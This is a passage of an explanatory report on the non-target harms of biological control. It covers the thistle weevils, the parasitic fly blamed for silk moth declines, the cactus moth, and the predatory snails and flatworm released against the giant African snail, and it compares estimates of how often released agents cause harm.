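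The weevil might have evolved a taste for native thistles after its release. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity*, tested this idea by repeating the original experiments with Nebraskan weevils, whose ancestors had lived in North America for 28 generations. Each of 32 cages held two pairs of weevils, a branch of musk thistle and a branch of Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%. They laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle, and larvae grew larger there. On Platte thistle, larvae grew somewhat better if their parents came from that plant rather than from musk thistle, but the weevils' overall preference had not changed.

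The original tests were therefore accurate about which plants the weevil preferred. The mistake was to assume that this preference would protect native thistles. A preference for musk thistle does little to protect a native thistle where no musk thistle grows, and insects can devastate their second choice if enough of them arrive. Predicting that would have required information about how many weevils to expect and how many seeds each plant population could lose without declining.

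The researchers expected the weevil to attack native thistles and accepted this, but they did not foresee the scale of the attacks. The Department of Agriculture let people move the weevil freely between states until August 2000, more than two decades after the first reports that it was breeding on native species.

### The fly that attacks silk moths

Entomologists knew that the fly *Compsilura concinnata* was a generalist. Its main target, the spongy moth, has one generation a year, while the fly has three or four, so the fly needs other caterpillars to get through the summer. They considered its use of other hosts an advantage, partly because it allowed the fly to spread ahead of the moth.

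In 1915 the Department of Agriculture began a 15-year survey that proved the fly had a wide diet. Department staff reared more than 300,000 wild caterpillars, and the fly emerged from about two-thirds of the 164 well-sampled species. Releases of the fly nevertheless continued until 1986.

In the late twentieth century, collectors noticed that giant silk moths had become rare in the north-eastern United States. In *The Effects of Compsilura concinnata*, Elkinton and Boettner describe putting 500 newly hatched cecropia caterpillars on 100 black cherry trees in a Massachusetts forest to find out whether the fly could be responsible. The cecropia is one of North America's largest native moths. Its caterpillars need about 60 days to develop, but none of the 500 lived longer than 40.

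To identify the cause, the researchers put out separate groups of 100 caterpillars, one for each of the first three larval stages. They left each group on nearby trees for about a week, then brought the survivors indoors to see what emerged from them. Among the caterpillars recovered, the fly killed 13% in the first stage, 27.5% in the second and 70% in the third. At those rates, a caterpillar's chance of escaping the fly through all three stages was 0.87 × 0.725 × 0.30, or about 19%, so the fly would kill about 81%. The total was probably higher, because the caterpillars had two more stages to go.

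The fly also parasitized other silk moths, including 67% of 117 promethea caterpillars after six to eight days outdoors and 36% of 50 buck moth caterpillars on Cape Cod. The buck moths are especially useful evidence because they were wild and living where their mothers had laid the eggs.

Putting five caterpillars on a tree in the cecropia trial might have attracted unusual numbers of flies. Elkinton and Boettner checked this with the polyphemus moth by putting either one or five caterpillars on each tree. Single caterpillars fared better, but attack rates were still very high, and in some groups the fly attacked every caterpillar within a week.

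The fly seems less damaging farther south. In Virginia, Kellogg, Fink and Brower (*Parasitism of Native Luna Moths, Actias luna*, 2003) found that it attacked 0% to 62% of luna moth caterpillars, depending on the larval stage. Wasps had parasitized 47% of the flies in one generation and 16% in the next, and local silk moth populations were robust. Elkinton and Boettner had not seen these wasps in Massachusetts.

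Some researchers consider the fly the most likely cause of the silk moths' decline in the north-east. The moths did not recover after DDT spraying ended there in the 1960s, and street lamps, another proposed cause, are just as common in regions where the moths did not decline. Records of hawk moths also fit this explanation. *Are pollinating hawk moths declining in the Northeastern United States?* used 112 years of collection records and found declines in five of six summer species that feed on trees or vines, but in only one of nine that feed on other plants or are active only in spring. However, the evidence that silk moths declined comes mostly from collectors' recollections, and Louda and colleagues point out that several species have survived almost a century of attack. The trials prove that the fly kills a great many native caterpillars, but not how far it reduced the populations.

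Entomologists expected the fly to attack native insects and welcomed this, without asking how it would affect native populations. The fly brought little benefit. In a ten-year study of natural spongy moth populations, it never parasitized more than 20%, although it killed a much larger share in small experimental outbreaks and may help suppress outbreaks of that size.

### The cactus moth: safe in one country, dangerous in another

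The South American moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* passed its host tests, which correctly predicted its diet. Starving caterpillars nibbled other plants but could develop only on cacti, and in the field the moth lived on nearly every kind of prickly pear. After its release in Australia in 1926, the moth quickly controlled the invasive prickly pears. It caused no known harm to other species there because Australia has no native prickly pears.

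In 1957 officials released the cactus moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis to control native prickly pears that had become weeds. Within three years several of these species had become scarcer, including a shrubby one. Nobody considered the consequences for conservation at the time or studied them afterwards. American officials considered a release on the mainland in the 1960s but decided against it, partly to protect Mexico's prickly pear crops and partly because livestock and wildlife eat the plants.

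The moth reached Florida anyway, in 1989. It may have flown from the Caribbean or arrived on imported nursery plants. It now develops on five of Florida's six native prickly pears. In one study it damaged up to 90% of the plants of a common species, *Opuntia stricta*, and 15% of the monitored plants died. It has also hampered efforts to restore *O. corallicola*, a rare cactus that had already lost much of its habitat. By 1999 the moth had reached southern Georgia. *O. stricta* grows all around the Gulf of Mexico, so the moth could spread along it to the many native prickly pears of Mexico and the American South-West.

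Officials in the Caribbean accepted the damage to native cacti because it was the purpose of the release. The harm on the mainland came from later transport or natural spread, but officials had already refused a release there because they feared such harm. A host test shows only whether an agent attacks the plants on a list, so the list for Nevis should have included the plants of Florida and Mexico.

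### The harlequin ladybird

The harlequin ladybird feeds mainly on aphids but also eats the eggs and larvae of other ladybirds. In *Integrating adverse effect analysis into environmental risk assessment*, Paula, Andow and colleagues count 38 countries in the Americas, Africa and Europe where it has been introduced. As it spread through Europe, native ladybirds such as the two-spot became scarcer in many places.

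Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent decline in native ladybirds is due to predation. Harlequins eat native ladybirds, both in the laboratory and outdoors. But they also eat so many aphids that native ladybirds may leave farms and city trees for wilder places, where surveys are less likely to find them. Some apparent declines may therefore be partly due to movement. This happened in Utah with another introduced species, the seven-spotted ladybird. Native ladybirds nearly vanished from alfalfa fields after it arrived, but came back when a researcher restored aphids to their earlier numbers.

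Cage tests are a poor way to determine whether an introduced ladybird harms native species. In a laboratory arena, fewer larvae of a native species survived alongside seven-spotted ladybird larvae, but only when prey was scarce. In field cages, the researchers found no effect. A no-choice test would show that a harlequin ladybird can eat a native one, as many ladybirds can, but would reveal little about its effect on native ladybirds across a continent.

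The harlequin's diet made the harm foreseeable, but early ladybird programmes paid little attention to native species. American officials skipped pre-release studies for one ladybird programme because they wanted a fast response to the Russian wheat aphid. Later spread added to the harm in Europe, where a ladybird released in one country can fly to the next. Paula and colleagues note that international guidelines have not stopped agents from crossing borders this way.

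### How the rules tightened

For most of the twentieth century, many practitioners regarded biological control as free of risk. Officials in Hawaii released 84 species of parasitoids (insects whose young kill their hosts) to control moth pests, including 61 released before 1960 without screening for host specificity. When researchers later collected caterpillars in a remote forest on Kauaʻi, at 1,200 metres, 83% of the parasitoids they reared from them belonged to three of the introduced agents.

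In an influential 1983 critique, Francis Howarth, an entomologist in Hawaii, asked whether classical biological control was a panacea or a Pandora's box. Defenders replied that there was little evidence of harm, and Howarth answered that few people had looked for any. The studies of Platte thistle and silk moths around 2000 then measured the harm. Some critics wanted to stop biological control altogether, but most asked for better screening.

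New Zealand, Australia, South Africa and members of the European Union developed their own rules and risk assessment methods. Hawaii became so strict that introductions fell. But permits to move *Larinus planus* between American states in the 1990s apparently bypassed the main scientific advisory group. As late as 2017, Kaufman and Wright wrote that the United States still had no comprehensive method for assessing insect agents.

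Agents did become more specialized. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, classified 158 species of parasitoid introduced between 1985 and 2015 by the range of hosts that researchers had recorded for them:

| Recorded host range | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
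| A whole family or wider | 50% | 40% | 12% |

The remainder fell between genus and family or could not be classified for lack of information. The share of agents restricted to a single species or genus rose from 22% to 68%, and all of the increase in the last decade came from agents restricted to a genus. These agents have much narrower host ranges than *Compsilura*, but a narrow range does not guarantee safety, since the cactus moth also keeps largely to one genus. Newer agents have also had less time to turn up on unexpected hosts.

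Weed agents also seem to have improved. According to Undark, a review led by Hariet Hinz of CABI, a non-profit research organization, found that nearly 20% of those released before 1960 had attacked non-target plants, compared with about 5% of those released from 2009 to 2016.

### Are the rules now too strict?

Releases against both weeds and insect pests have declined sharply worldwide in recent decades. Some researchers think regulators now reject agents that would do more good than harm. *Successes we may not have had*, also led by Hinz, identifies several weed agents that worked well in the United States but would probably not get approval today. This is because a no-choice test counts every plant on which an insect can develop, including many it would seldom touch outdoors.

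Delaying a release can also do harm. In 2005 an invasive gall wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the wiliwili, a native tree of the islands' dry forests. People started storing seeds in case the tree died out. In 2008 the state released an African wasp that attacks the gall wasp, and the trees recovered enough that Mark Wright, an ecologist at the University of Hawaii, says the release may have prevented their extinction. If the permit had taken 15 years, the African wasp might have arrived too late.

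Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden and her colleagues argued in 2019 that people should use biological control less often, regulate it better and monitor it more. *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)* replied that all their examples of harm came from first-generation programmes that do not represent current practice. This is fair for *Rhinocyllus*, which was released after testing on only one North American thistle. It is less convincing for *Larinus planus*, because agencies spread that weevil in the 1990s after tests that met the standards of the time.

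Havens also worries that agents will evolve to use new hosts, especially if they run out of the old one. Hinz and George Heimpel, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, think a specialist might gradually shift to a very close relative of its target, but Heimpel knows of no case in which one jumped to an entirely different host. The preferences of Nebraska's thistle weevils have not changed, which supports their view. But Louda and colleagues found that none of their ten projects had studied evolution directly, and long-term monitoring is scarce because funding tends to end once a pest is under control. New Zealand is an exception. Its researchers survey the whole country for non-target attacks and have found some minor ones, which they have used to improve their tests.

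Heimpel, Abram, Causton and colleagues propose that regulators weigh the expected benefits of a release directly against its risks. The risks include indirect harm, which they expect mainly from agents that feed on a pest without controlling it and so become numerous, as the knapweed gall flies did. Regulators using this method would favour an effective agent with a slightly wider host range over an ineffective specialist, even though the specialist would rank as safer on host tests alone.

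### Whether to readmit some generalists

The same reasoning has led to renewed interest in generalists. Some pests have no specialist enemies that researchers can rear or that kill enough of them. Current European guidelines make generalists hard to approve, because applicants can answer the required questions with confidence only for specialists. Brazil and New Zealand have also refused permits for predators that growers use in greenhouses elsewhere, according to Paula and colleagues. Brazil rejected a predatory mite in 2018 because it had no suitable method of assessing the risk, and New Zealand rejected a predatory bug in 2014 because the bug would probably establish outdoors.

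The number of species an agent eats is also a crude measure of danger. Some predatory mites eat many species, but only ones that live in the same way, such as mites that spin webs on leaves, so they pose little threat to anything else. But an agent with only two hosts can exterminate the rarer one if the more common one keeps the agent well fed, as the apparent-competition model predicts.

Paula and colleagues consulted 47 experts from 14 countries in a year of online discussions and developed a three-tier assessment to replace the simple preference for specialists. Experts first judge whether the agent is likely to establish itself and whether it could do any harm. If they can't rule harm out, they estimate its effects in 19 categories, including beneficial ones. If any risk exceeds a set threshold, the applicant must identify the species in danger and supply actual data on long-term and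 indirect effects, or the regulator can dismiss the petition.

The plan's main weakness is that its first two tiers depend heavily on expert opinion. Experts wrongly judged that *Rhinocyllus* would do little harm to native thistles, even though it had far fewer potential victims than a generalist predator would. Louda and colleagues recommended avoiding generalists altogether, partly because tests are more reliable for agents with narrower diets. The case for readmission is strongest for greenhouse predators that could not survive a winter outdoors, since growers can stop releasing them if something goes wrong. For an agent that would establish permanently, regulators would have to rely on predictions about hundreds of untested species.

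## Why failed releases were reported as successes

When a host test misses a danger, checking the results of the first release can prevent more bad ones. Officials who released predators against the giant African snail checked the results, but several concluded that the predators had worked. They then sent the same predators to other islands.

### A decline that would have happened anyway

People usually ask for a control agent when a pest outbreak is at its worst, and from that point pest numbers are more likely to fall than to rise. If they fall after a release, the agent gets the credit, even if they would have fallen without it.

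Suppose the number of pest snails per hectare on an island varies randomly from year to year, with every whole thousand from 1,000 to 10,000 equally likely. Officials release a predator only after a year with 10,000. The next year's count has a 90% chance of being lower and will average 5,500, a fall of 45%, even if the predators kill no snails. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real snail numbers depend partly on the previous year's, so the fall would take longer. It would also be larger if the pest was going through a boom and bust.

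A control island, which has the pest but gets no predator, gives an idea of how much of the decline would have happened anyway. In this second invented example, snails are equally dense on two islands when officials release a predator on one of them:

| Island | Snails per hectare at release | Four years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With predator | 100,000 | 20,000 | −80% |
| Without predator | 100,000 | 25,000 | −75% |

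An official who visited only the first island would report that the predator had removed 80% of the snails. But if that island would have followed the same course as the second without the predator, it would have had 25,000 snails per hectare rather than 20,000, so the predator removed only a fifth of them. This estimate is uncertain because two islands rarely follow exactly the same course. A convincing study would need several islands with the predator and several without it.

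### Giant African snails declined without predators

French Polynesia accidentally provided a comparison between places with and without the wolfsnail. Giant African snail numbers on Moorea peaked in 1978, the year after the wolfsnail's release, and then declined. But Clarke and colleagues report the same decline in valleys the wolfsnail had not reached, and on Huahine, which had no wolfsnails at the time. Many empty, unbroken shells lay all over Moorea, which suggested an epidemic, although predatory flatworms were another possible cause.

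The native *Partula* snails, by contrast, disappeared only where the wolfsnail had arrived. The wolfsnail may still have had a smaller effect on the pest, since it eats young giant African snails.

An earlier success story, from the Mariana Islands, has a similar flaw. In 1950 a committee on insect control released a small African predatory snail, *Gonaxis kibweziensis*, on the island of Aguiguan. The estimated number of giant African snails there fell from 1,122,500 to 37,600 between two surveys taken two years apart, and supporters took this 97% fall as a sign of control. But Gerlach and colleagues note that observers had reported mass deaths of snails in the Marianas before the predators arrived, and on other islands without them. Sri Lanka's giant African snails were declining by 1910, about forty years before anyone released wolfsnails there. On two small islands in the Seychelles the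 pest died out with no sign of a predator.

Nobody knows what causes these declines, but disease is the most common suggestion. Many of the snails have pale skin lesions associated with a bacterium, *Aeromonas hydrophila*, including 51% of a sample of 85 from the Seychelles. The bacterium lives almost everywhere, so it may not be the cause. Albert Mead, an American specialist on the giant African snail, found evidence linking disease to falling numbers, but wolfsnails invaded during the study and he could no longer tell whether disease or the wolfsnails had caused the decline.

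### The Hawaiian evidence

Hawaii's claims of success came early. In December 1957, two years after the first wolfsnail releases, C. J. Davis wrote in *Recent Introductions for Biological Control In Hawaii* that the wolfsnail was the most promising control for the giant African snail. Davis worked for the agricultural board that had released the wolfsnail, and he directed many of the releases himself.

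Davis and Butler (1964) provided the fullest evidence in *Introduced Enemies of the Giant African Snail, Achatina fulica Bowdich, in Hawaii*. They measured more than 7,200 giant African snails on Oahu and Maui. In September 1958, they painted white bands on 1,000 snails in a 20-foot circle on Mount Tantalus, above Honolulu. Three years later they found only 168 snails there. At Tantalus and a second site, Kaneohe, small snails had almost vanished, and the adults were about half an inch longer than before. Davis and Butler concluded that predators were eating the eggs and young, leaving a population of ageing adults.

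Davis and Butler gave the wolfsnail only part of the credit, ranking it second to the African predatory snail *Gonaxis quadrilateralis*. On Tantalus, the wolfsnail had multiplied and then almost disappeared, and *G. quadrilateralis* had taken over. Yet other places imported mainly the wolfsnail, often on the advice of authorities in Hawaii.

A population of ageing adults shows that few young are surviving, but not why. Cowie, in *Can snails ever be effective and safe biocontrol agents?* (2001), objects that heavy predation should have left many shells from young snails, whereas Davis and Butler found few on Tantalus. This objection isn't decisive, because wolfsnails swallow the smallest snails whole and *Gonaxis* eats eggs. But Davis and Butler did not investigate disease, so they could not tell an epidemic from predation.

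Davis and Butler had only one comparison site without the predators, Moanalua, where officials had forgotten to release either *Gonaxis* species and the researchers saw no wolfsnails. In January 1964 eggs and young snails were plentiful there, while the two main sites had almost no eggs and no young. This is evidence that the predators were working, but it comes from one visit to one site, with no earlier count to show how the snail population there had changed.

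Critics also complain that the Hawaiian studies ignored the breeding season. This is a bigger problem for a 1975 study by Nishida and Napompeth than for Davis and Butler, who visited both main sites in September 1958 and September 1961. Nishida and Napompeth collected dead shells only once at each of two places, had no comparison sites, and blamed predators for the lack of small shells. Earlier research had shown that few young snails would be present at that time of year.

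The predators may have had some effect in Hawaii, but nobody can say how much of the decline they caused or whether growers benefited. Gerlach and colleagues found no data from any of the programmes on changes in the damage the pest did.

### The flatworm in the Maldives

From 1981, agricultural agencies also released the New Guinea flatworm, *Platydemus manokwari*, against the giant African snail. It is about five centimetres long, eats many kinds of snail and, like the wolfsnail, follows their trails into trees.

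The first deliberate release was of 150 flatworms on Bugsuk, in the Philippines, in 1981–82. A year later, researchers counted live snails and empty shells and found that 84% of the snails were alive in areas without flatworms, but only 26% in an area with them. The difference is large, but the areas may have differed in other ways, and nobody did follow-up surveys to see whether the effect lasted.

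In 1985 officials released the flatworm on six islands in the Maldives. Snails declined at four of the six sites where it became established and at two of the nine sites without it. Chance could easily produce a difference this large. If the flatworm made no difference, snails would have declined at the same six of the 15 sites anyway. There are 5,005 ways to choose the flatworm's six sites from the 15, and 595 of them, or 12%, include at least four sites where snails declined.

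Even the number of flatworm-free sites with declines is uncertain. Gerlach and colleagues give the share as 11%, but two of nine is 22%, and 11% would be one of nine. If the correct number is one, the probability of getting such a result by chance drops to about 5%. A sample this sensitive to a single site can't establish whether the flatworm works.

On Fuvahmulah, one of the six islands, the flatworm had spread at most 180 metres in about a year, enough to cover roughly ten hectares. The programme's report nevertheless attributed control of the snail to the flatworm, although it also recorded snail declines on islands where the flatworm seemed not to have established.

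Later evidence on whether the flatworm controls giant African snails is mixed. The snails were still abundant around Manila decades after supporters announced that the flatworm had controlled them there. They were also abundant in 2011 throughout Pohnpei, in Micronesia, where the flatworm had been present since at least 1992. The best evidence that it works comes from Japan's Ogasawara Islands. Snail numbers fell after 1985 both on Chichijima, which has the flatworm, and on Hahajima, which does not. By 2001 they had recovered to 38% of their peak on Hahajima but remained at 8% on Chichijima. The flatworm may therefore have prevented a recovery, even if it did not cause the original decline, but this is only one pair of islands.

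### How far the flatworm spread

By 2020 the flatworm had reached 28 island groups and the mainlands of Myanmar, Thailand, Malaysia, China and the United States. Official programmes had introduced it only to the Philippines, the Maldives and Samoa. Most of its other spread was probably accidental, in soil and potted plants. Biologists documented two new invasions in the 1970s and 17 between 2010 and 2020, although some of that increase may reflect greater awareness. The flatworm leaves no shell when it dies, so surveyors can easily miss it.

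The flatworm's effect on native snails is clearest on Chichijima. Biologists believe that it has exterminated 16 of the island's 25 native species, and only three coexist with it. The ranges of five species of *Mandarina*, a genus of snails found only in the Ogasawara Islands, shrank as the flatworm spread. By 2014 only one of the five remained, on two small peninsulas. In Florida, where biologists first found the flatworm in 2012, it has killed large numbers of *Liguus* tree snails.

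The flatworm also eats wolfsnails. Guam had so many wolfsnails in 1984 that officials sent some to Samoa, but by 1992 biologists could find none on Guam. They attribute the loss to the flatworm.

Some officials justified releasing snail predators on health grounds, because the giant African snail carries rat lungworm, a parasite that can cause meningitis in people. But the flatworm and the wolfsnail carry it too. In one Hawaiian study, 21% of wolfsnails were infected, compared with 11% of giant African snails.

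### Why the releases continued

Warnings and releases overlapped for decades:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Mead warns against releasing predatory snails; Hawaii releases the wolfsnail |
| 1969 | The zoologist Henry van der Schalie describes the damage in Hawaii |
| 1974–77 | French Polynesia releases the wolfsnail on Tahiti and Moorea |
| 1980 | American Samoa releases it despite written protests from snail experts |
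| 1984 | The South Pacific Commission is still recommending it |
| 1989 | The World Conservation Union condemns further releases |
| 1992–93 | Releases in the Marquesas and on Futuna |
| 1996–2001 | Samoa's agriculture ministry releases the flatworm |

Gerlach and colleagues count the Futuna release as the last official one for the wolfsnail, but elsewhere in the same review they call it unofficial and say it broke a ban. People have continued to move wolfsnails within island groups since then.

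Ignorance explains little of this history. In a defence of the predatory snails published in 1956, Cyril Pemberton, the entomologist who had brought the cane toad to Hawaii, dismissed their effect on native species as unimportant. Davis and Butler listed native snails among the predators' prey but did not treat this as a problem. Christensen, Cowie and colleagues (2021), in *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, reject the common defence that untrained people acting without supervision caused the early disasters. Trained entomologists made the Hawaiian releases under a state regulatory system that dated from 1944.

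Entomologists' training may have been part of the problem. They were used to working with insects, many of which attack only a few hosts, whereas most predatory snails eat whatever snails they can catch. Mead warned in the 1950s that experience with insects did not qualify anyone to take irreversible steps with molluscs. Cowie and his co-authors make the same complaint about recent programmes. As mollusc specialists, they have an interest in being consulted, but the record supports them on this point.

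Officials were also under pressure to act. In the 1950s parts of Oahu had an estimated 60 to 80 giant African snails per square metre. Public pressure led Hawaii to release *Gonaxis kibweziensis* in 1952, before the trials on Aguiguan had finished. Voters could see the pest in their gardens, but many islanders did not know that their forests had unique native snails.

Officials in one place relied on reports of success from another. Persuaded by the supposed results in Hawaii, a British Commonwealth institute released wolfsnails in Bermuda in 1958 to control two other pest snails. In 1963 the programme's supporters called it "spectacularly successful" against one of them, but surveys more than thirty years after the release found that it had controlled neither.

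People had little obligation to correct such reports. Weed control programmes have an international code of practice, under which they should monitor the target and other species and stop releasing agents that do not work. Christensen and colleagues found no equivalent for agents used against animal pests. Agricultural authorities also released the predators, while a different part of government dealt with the harm. The US Fish and Wildlife Service now lists nine species and one whole genus of Pacific land snails as endangered or threatened, all partly because of those releases.

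### Promotion in the Solomon Islands

The flatworm *Platydemus manokwari* followed the same pattern. In 2002 a newsletter from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization named it as the control agent for the giant African snail in Samoa and Vanuatu. PestNet's *Platydemus manokwari, a warning, references* (2003) criticized that newsletter and quoted a Pacific Community leaflet, which stated that the flatworm had achieved "good control" in Guam, the Northern Marianas and the Maldives. The leaflet advised a risk assessment before any release, but the warning predicted that a farmer losing crops would not wait for one.

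The giant African snail became established around Honiara, the capital of the Solomon Islands, in 2006, and biologists first recorded the flatworm on the same island in 2014. Devpolicy's *Giant African Snails* (2017) reports that the national biosecurity agency had 2 million Solomon Islands dollars a year for all pest control, while managing this snail alone would cost about 10 million. A predator that spreads by itself is attractive on that budget. Hopes for the flatworm rested partly on successes the FAO had reported elsewhere, but Devpolicy found no appreciable effect on the snail or the damage around Honiara.

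In 2020 Gerlach and colleagues reported that the agency was promoting the flatworm and moving it to new areas. The flatworm may be native to the Solomon Islands, which would reduce the danger to some local snails. The environment ministry gives hand collection and bait as an example of how to deal with the pest.

An undated Solomon Islands Government notice describes villagers at Komuniboli, in East Guadalcanal, helping biosecurity staff set up four trial blocks with the flatworm. The trial could finally provide good evidence of whether the flatworm works, but only if staff also monitor similar blocks without it and the flatworms stay in their blocks.

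## How often biological control causes serious harm

Researchers have studied the wolfsnail, the mongoose and the cane toad closely because these animals did so much damage, so they are a poor guide to how often biological control goes wrong. Estimates of the share of agents that cause harm range from more than a fifth to far less than 1%. The estimates differ mostly because researchers define harm differently and include different agents in the total.

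### How many agents establish and succeed

Most agents released against insects die out. Of the 6,158 introductions by 2010, about a third (2,007) produced a permanent population, and a tenth (620) brought the pest under satisfactory control. Seehausen and colleagues (2021) consider the 10% figure conservative because it includes many poorly designed programmes.

Agents released against weeds have done better. By 2012, programmes had made 1,555 releases of 468 species, and 63% of the releases led to established populations. The agents achieved some control of 115 of the 175 weeds they targeted. The standard for control was fairly generous, because a weed qualified if one agent reduced the need for other control methods in one country.

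Van Lenteren and Bueno report that 38% of 595 introductions in Latin America and the Caribbean before 1980 produced established populations, compared with 51% of 164 later ones. They attribute the increase to the more thorough studies researchers now do before a release.

An agent that dies out soon after release can do little lasting damage, but most counts include it among the harmless agents. Only a third of insect introductions became established, so the rate of harm per established population is about three times the rate per introduction.

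### Attacks and population declines

The highest figures come from counting any attack on a species other than the target. Messing and Wright cite surveys in which 22% of 243 agents released in Hawaii had attacked other species, and 16% of 313 parasitoids released in North America had attacked native species. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) found records of attacks on native or useful plants for 60 of the 457 agents released against weeds worldwide by 2008, or 13%.

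Many of these attacks were trivial. Hinz and colleagues sorted 132 cases by how long the damage could last. In 14%, a swarm of agents had run out of weeds and fed on unrelated plants for a few days or weeks. In 44%, the agent spilled over onto relatives of the weed but could not persist on them once the weed was gone. In 33%, it could live on the other plant permanently. They think that only two of the 457 agents, the thistle weevils *Rhinocyllus conicus* and *Larinus planus*, could reduce the populations of other plants, but they note that few studies have looked for such reductions after a spillover.

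Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, found that 43 of 512 weed agents had any recorded effect on non-target plants, and only four (0.8%) had a moderate or worse effect. They graded damage on a five-step scale. "Minimal" means occasional feeding, and "minor" means damage from which the plants recover. At "moderate", the agent breeds on the plant and reduces its reproduction across a population. "Major" is an easily detectable decline, and "massive" is a rapid decline or the loss of a species. The four agents were the cactus moth, the two thistle weevils and a third weevil, *Trichosirocalus horridus*, also released against thistles. The cactus moth accounted for at least seven of the 11 moderate or worse cases.

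In the Latin American review, the rate of serious harm depends on which species are counted. Van Lenteren and Bueno examined 1,099 natural enemies of pests and found reports of serious harm from three introduced species: the harlequin ladybird, the cane toad and the mongoose. That is 0.3% of the total, but most of the 1,099 were native species. The rate rises to 0.7% of the 454 exotic species, and to 1.5% of the about 200 exotic species known to have established. The review covers predators and parasitoids, so it does not count the cactus moth's release in the Caribbean.

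The lowest estimate dates from 2018, when two biological control researchers listed every agent with well-documented effects on populations of native species. They found ten: the mongoose, mosquitofish, the cane toad, the wolfsnail, *Rhinocyllus*, two parasitoids and three seed flies. They compared these with the 226 insect pests and 57 weeds that agents had at least partly controlled, and put harmful cases at far less than 1%. That is correct as a share of all introductions against insects and weeds, since ten out of roughly 7,700 is 0.13%. But there was one harmful agent for every 28 pests at least partly controlled.

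| Agents or introductions counted | What counted as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 243 agents in Hawaii | Any attack on another species | 22% |
| 313 parasitoids in North America | Any attack on a native species | 16% |
| 457 weed agents worldwide | Any attack on a native or useful plant | 13% |
| 512 weed agents worldwide | Reduced reproduction or numbers in a plant population | 0.8% |
| 454 exotic enemies of pests in Latin America and the Caribbean | Reports of serious harm | 0.7% |
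| About 7,700 introductions worldwide | Well-documented effects on native populations | 0.13% |

The safety record seems to be improving. Hinz and colleagues report that 18% of weed agents first released by 1960 attacked other plants, compared with 10% of those first released from 1991 to 2008. The share that could live permanently on another plant fell from 12% to 1%. However, newer agents have had less time to reach new plants. *Rhinocyllus* took more than twenty years to reach the Nebraska prairie where it did its best-documented damage.

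### What the counts leave out

The 2018 list omits several agents that did well-known damage. It leaves out the cactus moth in the United States because nobody deliberately released it there, and the harlequin ladybird in Europe because growers introduced it for temporary control. It also leaves out agents such as *Larinus planus* that first arrived by accident. These exclusions are reasonable for judging official decisions to release a permanent agent, but they leave out some of the harm from moving agents around the world.

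Unplanned spread is common. Of the 457 weed agents that Hinz and colleagues studied, 67 reached other countries without a deliberate release, and 14 of those (21%) attacked plants other than their target weeds there. The rate for all weed agents is lower, at 13%, but it includes agents that never established and so could not spread. About 71% of weed agent species have established somewhere. If that share also applies to the 457, about 18% of the established agents have attacked other plants, which is close to the 21% for those that spread.

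The 2018 researchers also concluded that introductions causing direct harm seem to have stopped after the 1960s. But they dated each agent by its first release, so the wolfsnail appears under 1955, and its 1977 release on Moorea, one of the field's best-documented disasters, is not listed separately. Suckling and Sforza date the release of *Trichosirocalus* to 1974, although they are unsure whether its effects are moderate. The list also omits the New Guinea flatworm, which officials first released in 1981–82.

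Success and harm also had to meet different standards of proof. An agent counted as a success against an insect if it achieved partial control in one country, and such judgements often rest on published opinions. It generally counted as harmful only if a field experiment showed that it reduced a native population. Few researchers have looked for such reductions.

Programmes seldom monitor their releases for long enough to notice side effects. New Zealand's surveys, which are probably the most thorough, give an idea of how much other countries miss. Eight of the 50 weed agents released there (16%) are known to have attacked other plants, but researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50. Among those 33, the rate is 24%. If that rate applied worldwide, about 110 weed agents would have attacked other plants, rather than the 60 on record. This estimate is rough because researchers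 in New Zealand may have chosen to survey the agents that worried them most.

The gap is probably wider for agents that attack insects. A worldwide review found measured effects on native biodiversity for only eight of the more than 2,000 agents released against insects and their relatives. For most of the others, nobody has the population records needed to detect a decline. Van Lenteren and Bueno, who had to rely on secondary accounts, acknowledge that programmes usually did not monitor harmful effects until about fifty years ago. They expect that many small declines in native insects went unnoticed.

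Some errors in the counts overstate harm. When an agent was released against four weeds in one country and attacked another plant, Hinz and colleagues usually had to count all four releases as harmful. They also included three agents that may not have caused the damage blamed on them. These errors are small compared with those caused by the lack of follow-up.

### The argument over missing evidence

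Critics and defenders of biological control largely agree that documented disasters are rare but disagree about what this means. Simberloff and Stiling (1996), in *How Risky Is Biological-Control*, found few reports of damage relative to the number of releases but denied that this was evidence of safety. They wanted regulators to presume agents harmful until proven safe. In *Risks of Species Introduced for Biological-Control* (1996), they warned that there is so little monitoring that the known problems may be a small fraction of the total.

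In *Environmental impacts of classical biological control*, Howarth (1991) accepted that the method had benefited farming, public health and natural ecosystems, but blamed it for environmental damage and extinctions. *Biological control of invading species* (2000) criticized American regulations for relying on old laws that were meant to keep out farm pests and did little to protect native invertebrates.

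Advocates and critics of biological control have both sometimes claimed more than they could support. Messing and Wright quote a leading practitioner who wrote in 1974 that "no adverse effects on the ecosystem occur from biological control". By then the wolfsnail had been in Hawaii for nearly twenty years. Critics blamed biological control for the extinction of several Hawaiian moths, but some of these later turned up in abundant populations.

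Defenders reply that serious damage would be hard to miss. Suckling and Sforza think people would probably have noticed a collapsing plant population, and Hinz and colleagues expect the same for rare plants in the countries that use weed agents most. This is plausible for a large cactus beside a road, but much less so for a small moth or fly that few people can identify. Even the decline of Platte thistle was noticed partly because ecologists were already studying the plant.

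The other main reply is that recent agents have a better record. According to Messing and Wright, no agent approved in Hawaii from 1967 to 1988 was reported to have attacked a native species. From 1998 to the early 2010s, New Zealand approved agents against 11 weeds and four insect pests, with no sign of environmental harm. These results are encouraging, but New Zealand's 15 programmes are too few to rule out a serious risk. Even if each programme had a one-in-six chance of causing harm, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the 15 did, (5/6)¹⁵.

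Critics are right that a lack of reported harm does not prove safety, but they cannot show how much harm has gone unreported. The evidence supports a low rate of serious damage to non-target plants from modern agents released against weeds. The true rate of serious harm to native insects is unknown.

### Why rare disasters dominate the losses

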